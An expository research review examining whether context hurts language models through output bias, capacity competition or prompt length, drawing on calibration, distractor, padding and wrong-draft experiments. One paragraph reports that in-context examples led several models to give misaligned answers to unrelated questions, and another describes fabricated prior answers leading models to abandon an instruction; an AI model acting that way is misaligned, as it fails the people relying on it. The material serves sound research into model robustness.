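Capacity competition and the length effect differ most clearly in the filler column. If a page of spaces does as much harm as a page of algebra, processing the algebra cannot be the reason. Each prediction assumes that only one problem is present, but a real prompt can cause several at once. For example, a passage with a rival number in it might bias the answer, cause confusion and lengthen the prompt.

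### What calibration can miss

Calibration is a fair test of output bias only if the researcher also calibrates the model without the extra context. Many models already prefer some answers without that context, and correcting this preference can raise accuracy with the context even if the context caused no bias. After calibrating each condition separately, the researcher can then measure how much of the accuracy gap between them remains.

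Failed calibration does not prove capacity competition, because a fixed correction cannot fully remove a bias that varies with the question. Suppose the apple example adds 7 to the logit of 12 on the half of questions that resemble it and nothing on the rest. The average bias is 3.5. After subtracting that, 12 still leads 24 on the similar questions, 5.5 to 5, even though 24's lead over 28 has not shrunk.

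Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, express this mathematically. They split the difference between the model's log-odds for each label and the true log-odds into two parts, one that is the same for every question and one that depends on the question. They show that many existing calibration methods only move the decision threshold and so can correct only the first part. In their illustration, a model gets 30% of two-way choices right, and the best threshold raises this only to 50%. A correction that can also reverse the direction of the evidence raises it to 80%. The scores contained useful information but tended to favor the wrong answer, as in Laubrock's smaller model. However, a correction this flexible is a poor test of output bias, because it can also repair errors unrelated to a preference for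 certain answers.

Calibration is also hard to apply to open-ended answers. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that these methods need a known, finite set of labels, which free text doesn't have. For a task like the age puzzle, a researcher would first have to list candidate answers, and the result could depend on which ones the list leaves out.

### Why harder questions lose more accuracy

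Capacity competition predicts more damage on harder tasks, but a constant output bias can produce the same pattern in accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the right one and a shown one, and the context reduces the right answer's lead by 2 logits. On an easy question with a lead of 5, the probability of the right answer falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, a drop of 4 percentage points. On a harder question with a lead of 2, it falls from 88.1% to 50%, a drop of 38 points. On a question so hard that the right answer starts 2 logits behind, the drop is only 10 points, from 11.9% to 1.8%, because the probability was already low.

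Comparing losses in log-odds removes this distortion, since the loss is then 2 on all three questions. But log-odds are hard to estimate from sampled answers when a model is nearly always right. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires increasing its logit by 9.22. With a hundred sampled answers, a researcher could hardly tell those two probabilities apart, and so needs the model's own probabilities on easy questions.

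A bias that grows with difficulty is the one other explanation that would remain if the loss in log-odds were larger on harder questions. The model might rely more on the examples when it has little other evidence. In that case, the right answer would keep its lead over answers that the prompt never showed. If capacity runs short, that lead should shrink too, and most on the hardest questions.

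## Experiments in which wrong answers follow the examples shown

If context biases a model toward words and patterns in its prompt, its wrong answers should resemble that material more closely than its wrong answers do when the material is absent. Several experiments have found this resemblance, in outputs ranging from one-word labels to whole lines of reasoning. It is harder to tell whether the model also computed the right answer, as it would have under the output bias explanation.

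### Repeated labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a few solved examples followed by a new case. In one task, the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative. With one pair of examples, a version with 2.7 billion parameters labelled 88.5% of the reviews correctly. When the researchers swapped the order of the two examples, its accuracy fell to 51.3%, hardly better than guessing. Both prompts contain the same words, so length doesn't explain the difference.

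The researchers traced such swings to three biases, of which only the first two come from the examples. Majority-label bias favours labels that are frequent among the examples, and recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half were positive. The third, common-token bias, favours words that were common in the training data. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

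Even when a model's answers were biased, its probabilities often still distinguished the classes well. With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" too high a probability for most reviews. If a review had been labeled positive only when that probability was above 68%, instead of above 50%, 94% of the labels would have been correct. In signal detection terms, sensitivity was high but the criterion was misplaced.

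To correct the bias without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but after one pair of examples GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by the probability it gets for the content-free input:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{p(a \mid \text{question})}{p(a \mid \text{N/A})}$$

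The answer with the highest score wins. This amounts to subtracting a fixed amount from each answer's logit.

For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the biggest gain was on the encyclopedia task, where accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. But that prompt contained no examples, so calibration was removing a preference the model already had. A fairer test is the harm done by a single example, which lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four of the six classification tasks:

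| Task | Before calibration: no example → one example | After calibration: no example → one example |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | 36.0% → 25.9% | 38.7% → 61.6% |
| News topics | 44.7% → 33.0% | 63.2% → 59.6% |
| Types of question | 31.0% → 24.3% | 38.8% → 36.8% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 44.6% → 33.8% | 50.0% → 33.0% |

Calibration removed most or all of the harm on the first three tasks, as expected if output bias caused it. It did not do so on the fourth, but accuracy on that task varied so much from one example to another (a standard deviation of 17 points before calibration) that the result is weak evidence.

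Contextual calibration also helped BLOOM, a later open model, but not on every task. With four examples, it raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9%, according to *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022). Much of the gain came from one task, where accuracy rose from 29.1% to 64.8%. On another task, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.4%.

However, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that examples with random labels can improve performance nearly as much as correctly labelled ones, so models don't simply copy labels. When models do follow wrong labels, they may have learned something from them. Google's *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes tests in which every label was flipped, so that positive reviews counted as negative. Larger models were better at overriding what they knew and following the flipped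 labels, which is a correct reading of the examples and takes more ability, not less. It is also unclear whether following a wrong example is a failure when the examples are the only source of the rule. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that one example with a corrupted rule substantially lowered performance on such tasks, but that example is also evidence about what the rule is.

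Examples can influence answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* reports that 16 examples from one narrow domain led models from four families, including Gemini and Grok, to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions in 1% to 24% of cases. Larger models were typically more susceptible. Comparing the answers with the prompt word by word would miss this kind of bias.

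### Failed solutions

GPT-3 answered these questions in a word or two, but when a model writes out its reasoning, context can affect many steps before the answer. Cheng and colleagues studied this in their work on contextual drag, testing 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems. Four sets came from mathematics competitions, and the others covered general knowledge, science, code and the Game of 24.

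For each set, the wrong drafts in the prompts were real failed attempts by the three open-weight models that did best on it. The researchers kept only problems on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions, so the problems were hard but solvable. The prompt gave the problem, then one or two drafts.

Most open-weight models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics, and some losses on other tasks were larger. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 67.6% to 42.3% with one wrong draft and to 31.6% with two. The researchers tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on competition mathematics, where one draft never lowered their scores by more than about 6 points.

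They measured resemblance in the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. For 1, 4, 7 and 8, one solution is (8 − 4) × (7 − 1). Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. A wrong draft such as (8 + 4) × (7 − 1) is 1 edit from the solution because only one operation differs.

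Any two attempts with the same four numbers will be somewhat alike, so the researchers also measured how close a model's solutions were to the draft when the model had not seen it. Solutions written after seeing the draft were closer, even when the researchers removed a sentence telling the model it could reuse sound ideas from the draft. This is good evidence that the draft shaped the new solution, but not that the model repeated the draft's mistake, because a correct solution can also be close to a wrong draft, as in the example above.

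In a variant of the experiment that better indicates whether the models could still solve the problem, the researchers told them in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect. In the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B scored 78.3% without a draft, 41.6% with one, and 74.4% with one marked as incorrect. In the last case, the model still had the whole draft to read and check, so limited capacity for processing the draft can hardly explain most of the loss.

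However, the same warning made no difference on the ten competition problems where a wrong draft had cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 43.8% to 25.0% with the warning. Even in attempts where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it solved only 28.5% of the competition problems. Nemotron-7B solved 76.0% in such attempts, compared with 67.5% without a draft, although counting only attempts with a correct judgement selects for better attempts.

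These results do not rule out a length effect or a loss of capacity on the harder problems. The researchers varied the size of the model, the position of the draft, the instruction to check it, and the number and correctness of the drafts, but they never replaced the draft with unrelated text of equal length. Correct drafts, which generally raised accuracy, are not a fair control for the demands of reading a draft because they also give the model the answer.

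Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to repair the damage. One was to clean up the draft. In the more reliable version, the model wrote its own strategy and used it to keep only the draft's correct and useful steps. On difficult science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored without a draft. On problems from a 2025 competition, it recovered less of the loss, rising from 20.5% to 45.8%, compared with 58.6% without a draft. Like shortening a prompt, cleaning the draft would help under either explanation.

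The other remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its score on the ten problems from 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its score on a similar set from 2025 rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts. Because the wrong draft stayed in the prompt, the gain on the 2024 problems suggests that much of the loss on them came from how the model used the draft.

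### Worked examples that derail arithmetic

A worked example can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the example's solution is correct. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a problem in which Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and each pan holds 12 cupcakes. The problem asks how many pans she can fill, and the correct answer is 4. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly after an example about a bicycle. After an example about jars that each held 160 quarters, it multiplied 6 by 160 and arrived at 10 pans.

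The researchers ran this model on 1,319 school arithmetic problems with 45 different examples, one at a time. Average accuracy was 67.7%, and the best and worst examples were only about 4 points apart. But the model solved different problems depending on the example, and only 198 problems had the same outcome with all 45.

To study the errors, Yan and colleagues took problems that the model solved after more than 90% of the examples and paired each with an example after which it failed. They sorted 180 of these failures by hand:

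| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Content from the example in the answer | 17 |
| Wrong calculation | 41 |
| Wrong reasoning step | 57 |
| Endless repetition | 65 |

By this count, only 9% of the errors visibly resembled the example. Some of these are clear cases of output bias, because the model also wrote the right answer. In one, it correctly worked out that four schools had sent 48 people to a tournament, then added that "Ivanka and Woody" took 39 months to write their books, which was the answer to the example. Similarly, in one of the endless repetitions, the model correctly found that a farm produced 100 barrels of wine, then kept alternating "100 barrels" with "205 mph", the example's answer. In the sprinkles problem, by contrast, the wrong number appeared in the first step, and the model never wrote the right result.

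Most of the calculation and reasoning errors do not appear to follow the examples. In one problem, Aaron has 5 more jewels than half of Raymond's 40, which makes 25. The model wrote 20, which does not appear in the preceding example about flags. Capacity competition predicts plausible mistakes like this one. But the researchers had selected rare failures on problems the model usually solved, and almost any change to a prompt can cause an occasional error.

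Yan and colleagues estimate that the examples caused about 60% of the failures, based on measurements of which tokens most affected each wrong output. In 17 of the 20 calculation and reasoning errors they checked this way, the wrong output depended strongly on certain tokens in the example. This is evidence that the example mattered, but it doesn't show whether those tokens made the model favour a number in the example or disrupted its calculation.

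The researchers then stopped the model from attending to such tokens, about 16% of the tokens in an example, as it produced its output. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9% on multiple-choice algebra problems, but only from 70.3% to 71.2% on the school arithmetic. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 did not improve on the arithmetic. Blocking a token removes its influence on the answer and any attention it takes from other tokens, so the gains fit both explanations.

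### Examples that contradict an instruction

A model that gets arithmetic wrong may have lost the right answer. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) used a task that requires almost no computation. They told models to answer every question with a fixed phrase, such as "USA". They then added 1 to 50 questions to the conversation, each followed by the answer "EU", which they had written themselves but presented as the model's. They then asked a new question and recorded which of the two answers the model gave.

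Across five pairs of phrases and all conversation lengths, 13 models followed the instruction 27% of the time on average. The rate was 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, 49% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% for Qwen3 235B. After three contrary answers, only six models still followed the instruction more than half the time. No model would normally answer "EU" when asked for the chemical symbol for gold, so these errors come from the examples. A length effect is also unlikely, because three short questions and answers add little text.

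The models followed more demanding instructions more often, succeeding 43% of the time when they had to translate the question, write code or adopt a persona. Capacity competition predicts that they would follow such instructions less often. Camassa and Shiller attribute the difference to how varied the answers are. In a follow-up with three models, sorting questions into science or humanities with a one-word answer was about as fragile as repeating a fixed phrase, while writing a few sentences on a set topic was at least as robust as the other demanding tasks.

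Models followed the fixed-phrase instruction much more often when they reasoned before answering. Hermes-4 70B followed it 2% of the time without reasoning and 68% with it. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 64% with reasoning and either 10% or 17% without it, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. Reasoning gives the model more computation, but it also repeats the instruction just before the answer, where recency bias makes the model more likely to follow it.

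The written reasoning sometimes shows whether the model had found the right answer. In one case, Hermes-4 70B noticed that the earlier answers were mistakes and concluded that "every answer should be 'USA'", but then answered "EU". This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a model found the right answer but didn't give it. In another case, the instruction asked for Russian translations, but 43 earlier answers were in French, and the model decided that the user had probably meant French. The examples had changed which answer the model considered right, so there was no correct answer for an output bias to override.

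### Copying as a fallback

A model that can no longer work out the right answer still outputs something, and the prompt is a likely source. Its errors would then resemble the examples, even though it copied them only after losing the right answer. The resemblance is therefore evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show that the bias caused the drop in accuracy.

The age puzzle shows how misleading resemblance can be. Take the same starting logits as before: 5 for 24, 2 for 12 and 3 for 28. Suppose the apple example adds 2 to the logit of 12, and that a shortage of capacity then takes 2.5 off the logit of 24:

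| | 24 (right) | 12 (shown) | 28 (not shown) | Share of errors that are 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 27% |
| Bias only | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 73% |
| Bias and lost ability | 14.0% | 62.9% | 23.1% | 73% |

The bias alone lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the lost ability lowers it by another 52. But 73% of the errors match the example whether or not the ability is lost, because that share depends only on how 12 compares with 28. A researcher who looked only at the errors would blame the bias for the whole loss.

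Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four examples and then asked it for facts, such as where a person was born. The model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct for only 24.7% of the questions, so at least a quarter of all its answers were wrong repeats. If the bias had been overriding facts that the model could recall, calibration should have recovered many of them. It raised accuracy only from 35.8% to 37.4%, although a fixed correction like this can miss a bias that varies with the question. A simpler explanation is that this small model didn't know most of the facts and repeated an example because it had no better answer. That would be a lack of knowledge rather than a shortage of capacity, but it produces the same kind of copying.

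The objection has little force against Camassa and Shiller's fixed phrases, because a model needs no calculation to write "USA". It is harder to dismiss for competition mathematics, where a model that cannot finish its own solution may build on a wrong draft because the draft is the only complete attempt it has. That would explain why telling GPT-OSS-20B that the draft was wrong didn't help there, since the model would still lack a solution of its own.

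## Experiments that separate length from content

The added length could explain part of the loss that Cheng and colleagues found with wrong drafts. Other researchers have varied the number of tokens and their content separately.

GSM-IC gave an early hint that content matters. Shi and colleagues built its 58,052 problems by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems in many variations. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and whether its number was close in size to the problem's own numbers. Since every version had only one extra sentence, length can hardly explain differences between them. Accuracy depended on how much wording the sentence shared with the problem, but changing the number made no notable difference. A bias toward the number shown should be stronger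 when that number is a plausible answer, so this result fits item confusion better than output bias. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information also raised accuracy, although the instruction made the prompt longer.

*Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that models used information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Du and colleagues later put the evidence at the start of their prompts for this reason, to make it easy to find.

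### Irrelevant quantities in arithmetic problems

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* introduced GSM-DC, a set of generated problems in which researchers can choose the number of distractors and reasoning steps. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, with arrows showing which ones determine others. A program picks a chain of calculations that leads to the answer, adds quantities the chain does not need, and writes everything as sentences in shuffled order. In one two-step problem, a campus has 3 supermarkets of one brand, and a science park has 1 more supermarket of another brand than the campus has of the first. The hard version surrounds these two statements with 14 others about similar shops. All arithmetic wraps around at 5, so 3 + 2 makes 0 and every answer is from 0 to 4.

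Six models attempted problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. Step accuracy is the share of solutions in which every calculation is right. Path accuracy is the share that use every quantity they need and no others, regardless of arithmetic. Both fell as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1's step accuracy fell from 26% to 2%, and Grok-3-Beta's also fell by 24 percentage points. Final-answer accuracy fell less, perhaps partly because a random guess is right one time in five.

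The paper describes the error rate $E$ as growing with the number of distractors $m$ according to

$$E \propto m^{\delta}$$

For Grok-3-Beta, the reported exponent $\delta$ is 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems, but the five-step value does not match the reported accuracies. With an exponent of 0.49, going from 1 distractor to 15 would multiply the error rate by 3.8, taking it from 57% to more than 200%. The reported rise, from 57% to 81%, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

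In log-odds, Grok-3-Beta's loss on five-step problems is 1.17. Even if the loss on two-step problems were clearly smaller, that would not establish capacity competition. Suppose that distractors do the same harm to every step, that steps fail independently, and that one wrong step fails the whole solution. To match Grok-3-Beta's five-step results, each step's chance of success has to fall from 84.5% to 71.7%. The same harm per step then gives these results for shorter problems:

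| Steps | 1 distractor | 15 distractors | Drop in percentage points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 71.7% | 13 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 71.4% | 51.5% | 20 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 43.0% | 19.0% | 24 | 1.17 |

The loss in log-odds grows with the number of steps even though no single step becomes more vulnerable. Capacity competition would have to produce a steeper rise than this, and 100 problems per combination are too few to detect one. The standard error of the 1.17 is about 0.3, as large as the difference between the two-step and five-step losses in the table. Comparing the log-odds of individual steps would be a better test. The distractors also closely resemble the relevant statements and make the prompt longer, so item confusion and length could both contribute to the loss.

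Arithmetic errors on a correct path are more interesting, because a model that chose the right quantities has not confused them with others. The researchers trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. After training without distractors, it followed the right path on 41.3% of problems with distractors and also got all the arithmetic right on 35.9%, so about 13% of its correct paths contained a wrong calculation. After training with distractors, that share was 2%. The paper concludes that irrelevant context disrupts arithmetic as well as the choice of path, as capacity competition would predict. However, this compares two differently trained models rather than one model with and without distractors. Such errors also occur without distractors. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini gets 3 − 4 wrong in a problem where every statement is needed.

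Training on problems with many distractors prevented most of the damage distractors caused. On problems of up to 15 steps, the model trained without distractors solved 82.0% when there were none and 35.9% when there were some. An identical network trained on problems with many distractors solved 82.3% and 78.0%. Most of the first model's loss therefore came from what it had learned, not from its size or number of layers. Training with only a few distractors worked less well, giving 67.3% without distractors and 64.8% with them.

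On problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the model trained with many distractors solved only 19.9% without distractors and 18.6% with them. On these problems, the length of the reasoning was a much bigger obstacle than the irrelevant statements. When a second model scored partial solutions so that a search could drop the bad ones, accuracy with distractors rose from 18.6% to 24.2%.

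### Padding with less and less content

Du and colleagues added padding to prompts and removed the padding's content in stages. Each prompt contained the evidence needed for the answer, up to 30,000 tokens of padding, and the question. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks were school arithmetic, multiple-choice general knowledge, and writing short programs.

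The researchers first inserted essays by Paul Graham. In separate runs, they tested whether the models could still find the evidence by telling them to recite it and the question word for word, counting any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the general-knowledge problems exactly, the same as without essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral-7B recited 99% of the variable lists, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%.

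Du and colleagues call this perfect retrieval, but reciting a list is easier than using it, because each recited token leads to the next, while the sum requires three particular values out of 50. Because the recitation and the addition were separate runs, they also don't show whether the model retrieved the right values when it had to add them.

The next version replaced the essays with spaces. In the last version, the researchers masked the inserted tokens, which means that they blocked all attention to them. The model could then read only the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but the two were still up to 30,000 positions apart. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the variable sums fell from 97% to 47%. The table shows how many percentage points it lost with 30,000 inserted tokens of each kind:

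| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Spaces | Masked tokens | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| School arithmetic | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| General knowledge | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Programs | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

Masked tokens cannot be copied, take no attention from other tokens, and pass no information to the answer, so neither output bias nor capacity competition can explain a loss that remains after masking. The distance between the evidence and the question has still changed. In both of these models, that distance directly affects the attention scores, and Du and colleagues link the loss to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

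Llama-3.1-8B's performance dropped at least as much with masked tokens as with visible spaces on all four tasks, so attention taken by the spaces is unlikely to be the main cause. Mistral-7B's performance dropped less with masking on three of the four, so the spaces may have done some extra harm there. Essays hurt both models more than spaces did on every task, so content matters too. Either output bias or competition for internal capacity could explain that extra loss.

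The last column of the table comes from a test that kept the distance between the evidence and the question constant by putting the spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it. Llama-3.1-8B still lost 7 to 20 points, and Du and colleagues conclude that length hurts regardless of distance. But the model could still attend to these spaces. Masking them would be a sharper test, because nearly all of the loss should disappear if only the distances between readable tokens matter.

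Three closed models lost much less than the two open ones, although the researchers tested them only with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and at most about 3 on any other task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school arithmetic and lost at most 4 elsewhere. Both models got every variable sum right at every length.

The figures for Claude are unreliable. The rows for variable sums and programs are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error, and the table names Claude 3.5 while the text names Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's general-knowledge accuracy also falls from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so Claude probably often failed to reply in the required form. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

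With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, Mistral-7B answered 35.5% of school arithmetic problems correctly. Its accuracy rose to 66.7% when it first recited the evidence and then answered from a new, short prompt containing what it had recited. The same method raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays to remove, so not all of the gain came from shortening the prompt.

### Distance between examples and the answer

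Much shorter distances may matter when a model has to learn a rule from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models tasks in which pairs of inputs and outputs followed a hidden rule, such as keeping only the numbers after the first zero in a list. Models did better by an average of 5.1 percentage points when they answered immediately than when they first wrote out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT).

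Written reasoning puts text between the examples and the answer. To test whether this distance was the problem, the researchers had six models write something irrelevant before answering, either one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown from a number between 50 and 400. The irrelevant text was roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens long, and accuracy generally fell as it grew longer. The exception was the countdown on one language task, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

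Length could explain this decline, but so could competition for internal capacity, because the models had to write the sonnets and countdowns themselves. Putting the same text in the prompt would show how much of the decline remains when the models don't have to write it.

In another test, the researchers moved each model's written reasoning in front of the examples, so that the examples again came just before the new question. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary written reasoning but lower than with immediate answers. The amount of text was about the same, so total length doesn't explain the improvement. The shorter distance between the examples and the answer could explain it, but so could two other changes. The researchers also removed any final answers from the moved reasoning, and a wrong conclusion just before the answer could bias the output. Moving the reasoning also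 changes what the model can compute from it, because tokens placed before the examples cannot attend to them.

Written reasoning hurt the models partly by adding distance, but its content could also mislead them. On two of the tasks, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. When they reasoned, they often inferred the wrong rule.

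### Misleading passages at a fixed length

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept prompt length fixed and changed only the content. Each prompt contained a question, one passage with the answer, and many passages without it. Some were misleading Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the question. The rest were either a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove any misleading passage that contained the answer, and shuffled the passages to avoid position effects.

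They tested four models on four sets of questions, with 200 questions for each condition. These are the average accuracies across the four sets in prompts of about 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentences as filler:

| Model | No misleading passages | 1% misleading | 10% misleading | 100% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.1% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 82.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
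| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 63.0% | 42.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.8% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 78.4% |

The first 10% of misleading passages accounted for at least 70% of the total drop in the three smaller models and 44% in the largest. Each passage has only 100 to 150 tokens, so 10% of these longer prompts is roughly 100 passages. In prompts of 4,000 tokens, where 10% is only about three passages, the early drop was often small or absent.

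In the same data, plain filler can do little harm. With no misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 89.0% of one set of factual questions correctly at 4,000 tokens and 87.0% at 128,000. On questions that required combining several facts, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 70.0% over the same range. The same model lost 50 points on variable sums when Du and colleagues inserted 30,000 masked tokens. Length may therefore matter more when the model has to combine what it finds, which would also explain why Liu found neutral text nearly harmless for looking up a code. However, Qwen3-Next-80B showed no such drop on the questions that required combining facts, scoring 88.5% at 4,000 tokens and 90.0% at 128,000.

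Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to attention dilution. They measured attention scores in the small share of Llama-3.1-8B's heads that retrieve relevant passages. Misleading passages scored about 2 to 3 points below the passage with the answer, and filler scored about 7 to 10 points below it. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so the average gap of 5.83 between misleading text and filler means that a misleading token receives about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. When only 10% of the distractors are misleading, they already receive 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. Adding more misleading passages can raise that share only slightly, so the curve flattens.

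This explains the general shape of the drop but not its timing. When only 1% of the passages were misleading, the measured gap was even larger, at 8.0. By the paper's formula, these passages should cut the attention on the useful passage by about 97%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3.6 of the 20.6 points of accuracy it eventually lost. Accuracy evidently doesn't follow attention weight closely. Sharpening the attention weights slightly also lowered accuracy instead of raising it, though the researchers argue that sharpening fails because the model was trained without it.

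Because the length is fixed, the curve is good evidence that content matters. Item confusion is the most likely cause, since the misleading passages were about the same topic as the question. Item confusion and output bias would both lead models to take wrong answers from these passages, but the researchers scored answers only as correct or incorrect, so their results don't show whether this happened.

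The curve also implies that filtering out most of the misleading passages would recover only part of the lost accuracy. Replacing nine-tenths of them with filler would raise Llama-3.1-8B from 65.6% to 70.5%, still far below the 86.3% it scored with no misleading passages. In practice, a filter removes passages without replacing them, which also shortens the prompt. To separate the effect of removing misleading content from the effect of shortening the prompt, Gao and colleagues ran two kinds of filtering on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, starting from 131,000 tokens. One began with 80% misleading passages and removed only those, while the other began with 20% misleading passages and removed only random ones.

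Both kinds of filtering raised accuracy by nearly the same amount when prompts were cut to as few as 47,000 tokens. Their effects diverged only at 27,000 tokens, where 3% of the passages in one prompt were misleading, compared with 97% in the other. The researchers conclude that most of the gain from ordinary filtering comes from shortening the prompt, and that removing misleading passages has a separate benefit only when almost none remain.

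Attention dilution does not easily explain the gain from removing random passages. In the main experiment, 128,000-token prompts with 20% misleading passages contained about as many misleading passages as 32,000-token prompts with 80%. When random passages made up the rest, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.5% on the long prompts and 73.6% on the short ones. Dilution predicts little difference, unless random passages receive far more attention than the repeated sentences do. With the repeated sentences, the short prompts still scored higher, 75.1% to 69.5%. Distance is a plausible reason, because the useful passage was on average much further from the question in the long prompts.

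## Experiments that add things to remember or a second task

Most of the distractors described so far gave the model nothing extra to do. Competition for capacity should be easier to detect when the model has to use the added material, so other researchers have made models keep track of more items or do a second task alongside the main one. Psychologists have long used second tasks to study people, but they disagree about what the results show.

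### What a second task can reveal

In a dual-task experiment, people do two tasks separately and then together. If they do worse when combining them, one explanation is that both tasks draw on the same limited resource, such as attention. Norman and Bobrow set out the reasoning in *On data-limited and resource-limited processes* (1975). Performance is resource-limited if giving the task more of the resource would improve it. It is data-limited if the quality of the information limits it, as when someone tries to read a sign in thick fog. Most tasks are resource-limited up to some point and data-limited beyond it. *Resource Allocation Theory*, a course handout on the paper, shows this as a curve that climbs and then levels off.

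Researchers can also ask people to favour one task or the other and then plot performance on the first task against performance on the second. Suppose each task needs 60% of a shared resource for perfect performance, and accuracy falls in proportion when a task gets less. Someone who favours the first task scores 100% on it and 67% on the second, while an even split gives 83% on both. These points lie on a trade-off curve, where improving on one task lowers performance on the other. If each task needed only 50% of the resource, people could do both perfectly and there would be no trade-off. So even if adding a second task does no harm, the two tasks may still share a resource that hasn't run out.

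Tasks may draw on more than one resource. Navon and Gopher's *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* compares a person doing several tasks to a manufacturer making several products, and proposes a model with multiple capacities. Such a model suits a transformer, which could run short of attention weight, room in the residual stream or attention heads. Two tasks might compete for one of these but not the others.

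Navon later objected that a trade-off between two tasks need not mean they share a resource, because one task may produce something that disrupts the other. A person who does sums while remembering a phone number may mix up the digits, even with attention to spare. The equivalent in a language model would be item confusion. A second task also adds text, so an experiment needs a matched-length control, which is a prompt with the same number of tokens but without the second task's demands.

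### Variables that keep changing value

Wang and Sun blame limited working memory for the trouble their models had reporting the latest values of 46 variables from a stream of updates. But adding updates lengthens the prompt and gives the model more old values to confuse with the latest one. To separate these effects, they ran two more experiments in which each variable always had either 125 or 350 updates.

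In the first experiment, the researchers varied the number of variables in the stream and asked the model to report all of them. In the second, the stream always contained 46 variables, but they asked for the values of only some. Accuracy fell in nearly the same way in both, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of variables the model had to report. With the stream's length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick reported two variables with almost 100% accuracy, but 46 with less than 5%.

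This is the study's best evidence for capacity competition, because neither the length of the stream nor the number of old values, which was the same for every variable, can explain it. However, a model that reports 46 variables also has to write much more. By the time it reaches the last one, dozens of its own answers lie between it and the stream. If the model were already less accurate on the first variable it reported, the extra writing could not be the cause.

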